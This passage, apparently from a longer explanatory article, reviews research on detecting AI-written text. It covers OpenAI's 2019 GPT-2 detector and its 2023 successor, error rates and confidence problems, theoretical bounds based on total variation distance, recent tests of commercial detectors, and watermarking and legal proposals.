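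They also found that the detectors make errors with high confidence. They trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of writing, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this for each kind. The detectors gave 60% of 5,000 human texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. The average AUROC was still 0.934, because AUROC depends only on how the texts are ranked, and most machine texts scored even higher. A very high score on an unfamiliar kind of writing is therefore poor evidence that a machine wrote it. Pooling several collections for training did not eliminate the problem.

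Even after retraining, the detector's results can depend heavily on how a model samples its tokens, as they did in OpenAI's 2019 tests. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *OpenTuringBench*, trained OpenAI's detector further on news articles that seven newer models had written at a temperature of 0.01, which makes them choose the most likely token nearly every time. The detector then caught 77% of such articles, but only 46% when the same models wrote at temperature 0.7 and 12% at temperature 1. A smaller classifier with the same training still caught 98% at temperature 1.

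### The 2019 detector as a baseline

Shen and colleagues object that several recent papers introducing new detectors use OpenAI's 2019 detector as their RoBERTa baseline without retraining it. The new detectors were trained on text like the test texts, but the only model output in the old detector's training data was GPT-2's, so a large margin may be weak evidence that the new design is better.

Their clearest example is the paper that introduced MIRAGE, in which the new detector, DetectAnyLLM, had an average AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.510 for OpenAI's base detector. Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary RoBERTa-base on the same 500 pairs of human and machine texts and also got 0.934. RoBERTa-large got 0.963. DetectAnyLLM's whole advantage over the 2019 detector could therefore come from training on suitable texts.

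At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Anchor, the detector that came with the peer reviews, caught 63.5% of the reviews by GPT-4o, while a retrained RoBERTa caught all of them. But Anchor only learns a cut-off from the training reviews, whereas retraining adjusts all of RoBERTa's parameters.

The 2019 detector is still a fair choice for showing how well a free, downloadable tool performs, and Shen and colleagues accept it as an early reference. It remains easy to use for this because *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) includes both sizes of the detector among the 36 text detectors in its testing toolkit. The problem arises when a paper presents outperforming it as progress in detector design.

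### Why the ChatGPT abstracts were caught

The simplest explanation is that later models write more like people. Other factors probably matter too, because results also vary with the kind of writing, even for the same model. On text from Claude Opus 4, Jabarian and Imas got an AUROC of 0.78 for Amazon reviews but only 0.40 for résumés.

Part of the explanation may be that abstracts in leading medical journals are edited and much more uniform than novels, blogs and résumés. Nearly all the journal abstracts scored close to zero, which made them easier to distinguish from the generated ones. The detector may also have reacted to layout as well as to the prose, since only 8 of the 50 generated abstracts used the headings that the journal requires. Gao and colleagues did not test whether layout affected the scores.

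Differences in sampling could also have contributed. OpenAI trained the detector on GPT-2 text, some sampled at temperature 1 and some with nucleus sampling. Jabarian and Imas had their models write at temperature 0.7, while Gao and colleagues used ChatGPT's website and do not give its settings. Later chatbots also had kinds of training that GPT-2 did not, and none of these studies separated the effect of that training from that of sampling.

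A direct test would require giving newer models the same 50 titles and prompt that Gao and colleagues used, then running the results through the same copy of the detector. None of these studies did this, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the texts, the settings or a small sample.

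## How the release influenced work and argument on detecting AI text

When OpenAI published the output dataset, it asked other researchers to study how detectable GPT-2's text is. Some later datasets and tools name the release as their source. Other work resembles it but may not have been influenced by it, since fine-tuning RoBERTa on human and machine text was a fairly obvious approach by 2020.

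### Reuse of the data and the recipe

The clearest reuse of OpenAI's data is in the AI Text Detection Pile, a collection for training detectors. Its Hugging Face page, *Dataset Card for AI Text Dectection Pile*, lists 260,000 human texts from OpenAI's WebText sample and 260,000 machine texts from the output dataset. GPT-2 produced more than 60% of the collection's machine texts and ChatGPT fewer than 10%. A detector trained on all of it would mostly learn what GPT-2's text looks like, and Shen and colleagues' retraining results suggest that it would do badly on newer models.

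The software company Salesforce trained a detector in nearly the same way as OpenAI. Its post *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine-Generated Text* describes a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 250,000 human-written and 250,000 generated documents, the same numbers as in OpenAI's training sets. The post cites the papers on RoBERTa and GPT-3 but doesn't credit OpenAI's detector or dataset. Salesforce may well have known of both, since it also trained a detector on GPT-2 text, but the post doesn't establish that it drew on either.

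Salesforce wanted to detect text from its own model, CTRL, which lets users choose the style and subject of the output. A detector trained on GPT-2 text did fairly well on CTRL text, but one trained on CTRL text did poorly on GPT-2 text. Training a detector on text from several generators helped when someone had fine-tuned the generator it was trying to detect on new material. This would matter to a social media company, which usually doesn't know what model a spammer is using.

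### Use on ChatGPT's text

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Gao and colleagues ran abstracts it had written through the detector's public demo for their research. A teacher could paste in a student's essay just as easily. In the model card for OpenAI's base detector, Hugging Face's staff now strongly advise against using the detector on ChatGPT text to make "grave allegations of academic misconduct against undergraduates and others". They mention no particular case. Their wording suggests that they knew of such accusations or expected them, but it doesn't show how common the accusations were.

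### OpenAI's second classifier

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* announced a replacement for the GPT-2 detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. For the new training data, OpenAI split human texts into a prompt and a response, then had its own and other organisations' models respond to the same prompts. Each machine text therefore had a human counterpart on the same topic. GPT-2 had written the 2019 texts without prompts, so the first detector could have relied partly on differences in subject.

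According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*, the new classifier's human training texts came from WebText, Wikipedia and demonstrations that people had written for an earlier OpenAI model. The old classifier's human training texts had also come from WebText.

OpenAI called the new classifier "significantly more reliable" on text from recent systems than its "previously released classifier", which is almost certainly the 2019 detector. According to The Decoder, the new classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 on the validation texts, and the old one had 0.95. On a harder "challenge set" of English texts, the new one scored 0.66 and the old one 0.43, which is slightly worse than guessing.

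The new classifier sorted texts into five categories. The table shows how OpenAI's challenge set was distributed among them:

| Label | Classifier's score | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely to be AI-generated | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% |

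The last row shows the rates OpenAI announced. The classifier caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human texts. OpenAI had set the bar for "likely" high to keep false positives low. Even so, if 100 of 1,000 students submitted AI text, the classifier would flag 26 of them along with 81 honest students, so 76% of its flags would be wrong. It also cleared few human writers, labelling only 20% of human texts "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

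OpenAI acknowledged these weaknesses. Jan Leike, then head of its alignment team, told reporters that the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI also warned that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and could give wrong answers with extremely high confidence on text unlike its training data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had not evaluated it on student essays, which were what teachers most wanted to check.

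On 20 July 2023, OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy and said it was researching better ways to establish where text comes from. The 2019 detector, which had done worse on the challenge set, is still available to download.

### Whether to publish a detector

OpenAI could withdraw the second classifier because people used it through a website, but it cannot recall the GPT-2 detector, whose weights it had published. In November 2019 OpenAI acknowledged that releasing the detector would help research but would also help adversaries avoid detection. Anyone with a copy can privately test which texts it misses.

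The main argument for publishing a detector is that outsiders can check the developer's claims. Gao and colleagues, Ozaman, and Shen and colleagues could measure the detector's errors on new kinds of text because they had access to it. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the 26% and 9% measurements on the classifier it withdrew. Keeping the 2019 weights private would have offered limited protection, because the dataset was already public and Zhong and colleagues built a similar detector from it.

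The developer of a hosted detector can limit how often people use it and update it when they find ways to evade it. But OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether detection would have the advantage in the long run, even with such updates.

### The argument that detection must eventually fail

OpenAI's 2019 report on the staged release also contains an argument that detection based on content alone must fail in the limit. It depends on three premises:

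1. Training makes a language model's output more like human writing.
2. As models improve, the remaining difference shrinks towards zero.
3. A content-based detector has nothing to go on except the text.

If the difference reaches zero, any text is as likely to come from the machine as from a person, and no detector can do better than guessing. OpenAI's tests gave the second premise some support, because text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect, but they covered only four sizes of one model.

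The first premise fits GPT-2 better than later chatbots. GPT-2 learned only to predict human text, while developers train chatbots further to give helpful answers, which need not resemble what a typical person would write. Sampling also matters, because Top-K 40 would leave traces in the output of even a perfect model of human writing.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) express the argument mathematically in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, using a bound they credit to Sadasivan and colleagues. The bound uses the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of machine and human text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible groups of texts, between the chance that a machine text belongs to the group and the chance that a human text does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

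A detector in effect picks out one such group, the texts it flags. The true positive rate therefore cannot exceed the false positive rate by more than TV:

$$\text{TPR} \le \min(\text{FPR} + \text{TV},\, 1)$$

With TV = 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so averaging the right-hand side gives

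$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

At TV = 0.2 the best possible AUROC is 0.68. At TV = 0 it is 0.5.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the bound but think that people draw too gloomy a conclusion from it. It applies to one text at a time, and an investigator may have many from the same source, such as all the posts of a social media account. If the texts are independent, the distance between *n* machine texts and *n* human texts grows with *n*:

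$$\text{TV}_n = 1 - \exp(-nI + o(n))$$

Here *I* measures how easily the two distributions can be told apart, and is above zero unless they are identical. The term *o*(*n*) becomes negligible relative to *n* as *n* grows. Chakraborty and colleagues also estimate how many texts the best possible detector needs to reach an AUROC of ε when the distance for one text is δ:

$$n = \Omega\left(\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

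The symbol Ω means "at least on the order of". Halving δ quadruples the number in this formula.

For example, suppose a detector flags 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones, which makes it nearly useless on a single text. If an investigator checks 25 texts from one account and goes by the majority result, the verdict will be right about 85% of the time. With 101 texts, it will be right about 98% of the time.

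Longer texts also make detection easier. Chakraborty and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2019 detectors, as released, on machine-written continuations of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, including some by GPT-3.5 Turbo. AUROC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as they increased the length or number of texts.

Another of their results looks too good. A simple word-based classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 on single texts to 0.97 on pairs. If its scores followed a normal distribution, a second independent text should have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81. The gap may be because some texts appeared in both the training and test pairs, but this is a guess.

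The reply has practical limits. Texts by one author are rarely independent, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection requires more texts when they are related. A teacher often has only one essay. The formula also describes an ideal detector that knows exactly how likely humans and the machine are to produce every text, which no real detector knows. If TV were zero, no number of texts would help, but Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that models will reach that point because human writers are so diverse.

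### How close current models are to human writing

Epoch AI, a research group, published results in 2026 that bear on the second premise. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 297 passages from short, plain prompts and another 297 in the style of particular authors. The table shows how three commercial detectors did:

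| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| OriginalityAI | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

The three models are far more capable than GPT-2, yet the commercial detectors caught nearly all of their ordinary output. Better writing has evidently not made a model's default style hard to distinguish from human prose. The imitations support the premise more, since the same models were harder to detect when they copied a particular person's style.

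They are still far from the limit. Because TPR minus FPR can't exceed TV, a detector's results also give a minimum for TV. Pangram caught 90% of the imitations and flagged no human text, so TV is at least about 0.9 for passages of this length and about 0.75 for the scientific ones. These are estimates from a few hundred passages, but they are far above the 0.2 in the earlier example.

Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. If it had counted "mixed" as a detection, Pangram would have missed only 6% of the imitations and GPTZero 9%. OriginalityAI's errors on human text were mostly in fiction, where it flagged 10% of the passages, which would give novelists good reason to object even if it rarely misses AI text.

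### Information from outside the text

The third premise doesn't apply when a detector can use information beyond the ordinary wording. In 2019 OpenAI recommended combining detection with metadata and human judgement, and in 2023 it again described its classifier as a complement to other ways of finding a text's source. An account that posts hundreds of product reviews an hour is suspicious even if every review reads as though a person wrote it.

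Developers can also watermark a model's text with a hidden statistical pattern, or keep a private log of everything the model writes and search it for matches, much as a plagiarism checker does. Either method could work even if the model's unmarked text were indistinguishable from human writing.

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, proposed legally requiring developers to demonstrate a reliable way to detect a new state-of-the-art model's output before releasing the model, then offer the public a free detection tool. They wrote the report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, and used the release of GPT-2 as their main precedent.

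Their account of the precedent is somewhat generous. They concede that OpenAI never made a detector a condition of release, but argue that a workable one was "strongly implicit" in its decision. OpenAI gave a different reason in its November post. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave text from the 1.5B model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and text from the 774M model 6.72. OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to release the larger model, but did not say the same of the detector.

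Knott and colleagues also state that detectors were only 74% accurate on versions of GPT-2 customised for a particular domain. OpenAI reported 76% for fine-tuned output, and the 74% figure matches the word counter's result on ordinary temperature 1 text.

A revised version, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), followed in October and extended the duty to any such model intended for public use. It cites the group's July report but not OpenAI's report on GPT-2. Its argument also relies more on the developer's cooperation. Knott and colleagues expect detection from content alone to weaken quickly as models improve, so they argue that the organisation that builds the generator has to make its output detectable. OpenAI's first detector needed only samples of GPT-2's text and could work without such cooperation.

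They answer several objections. Any detector will make errors, and they would let those who interpret the law decide what error rates are acceptable, as long as developers test on texts not used in training. Providing a free tool costs money, but they suggest that companies could recover some of it through advertising. People will try to evade every detection method, so they argue that the law should require detectors to be reliable against the evasion methods of the time, not perfect.

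Open-source models are harder to deal with, because anyone can modify a copy. Knott and colleagues point out that most such models derive from a few well-known ones, whose licences could require users to keep the detection mechanism. They admit that state-sponsored groups would ignore this requirement. The EU's AI Act has since required providers to support detection, but such a law would not stop people from using models already in circulation.

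*Detecting AI fingerprints*, from the US think tank Brookings, adds that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. Users would therefore need a service that checks a text against many detectors, which Knott and colleagues also propose. But false positives would add up. If 20 detectors each independently flagged 0.1% of human texts by mistake, the combined service would wrongly flag about 2%. Brookings expects watermarking to work mainly for popular models and to be of limited use when the stakes are high.
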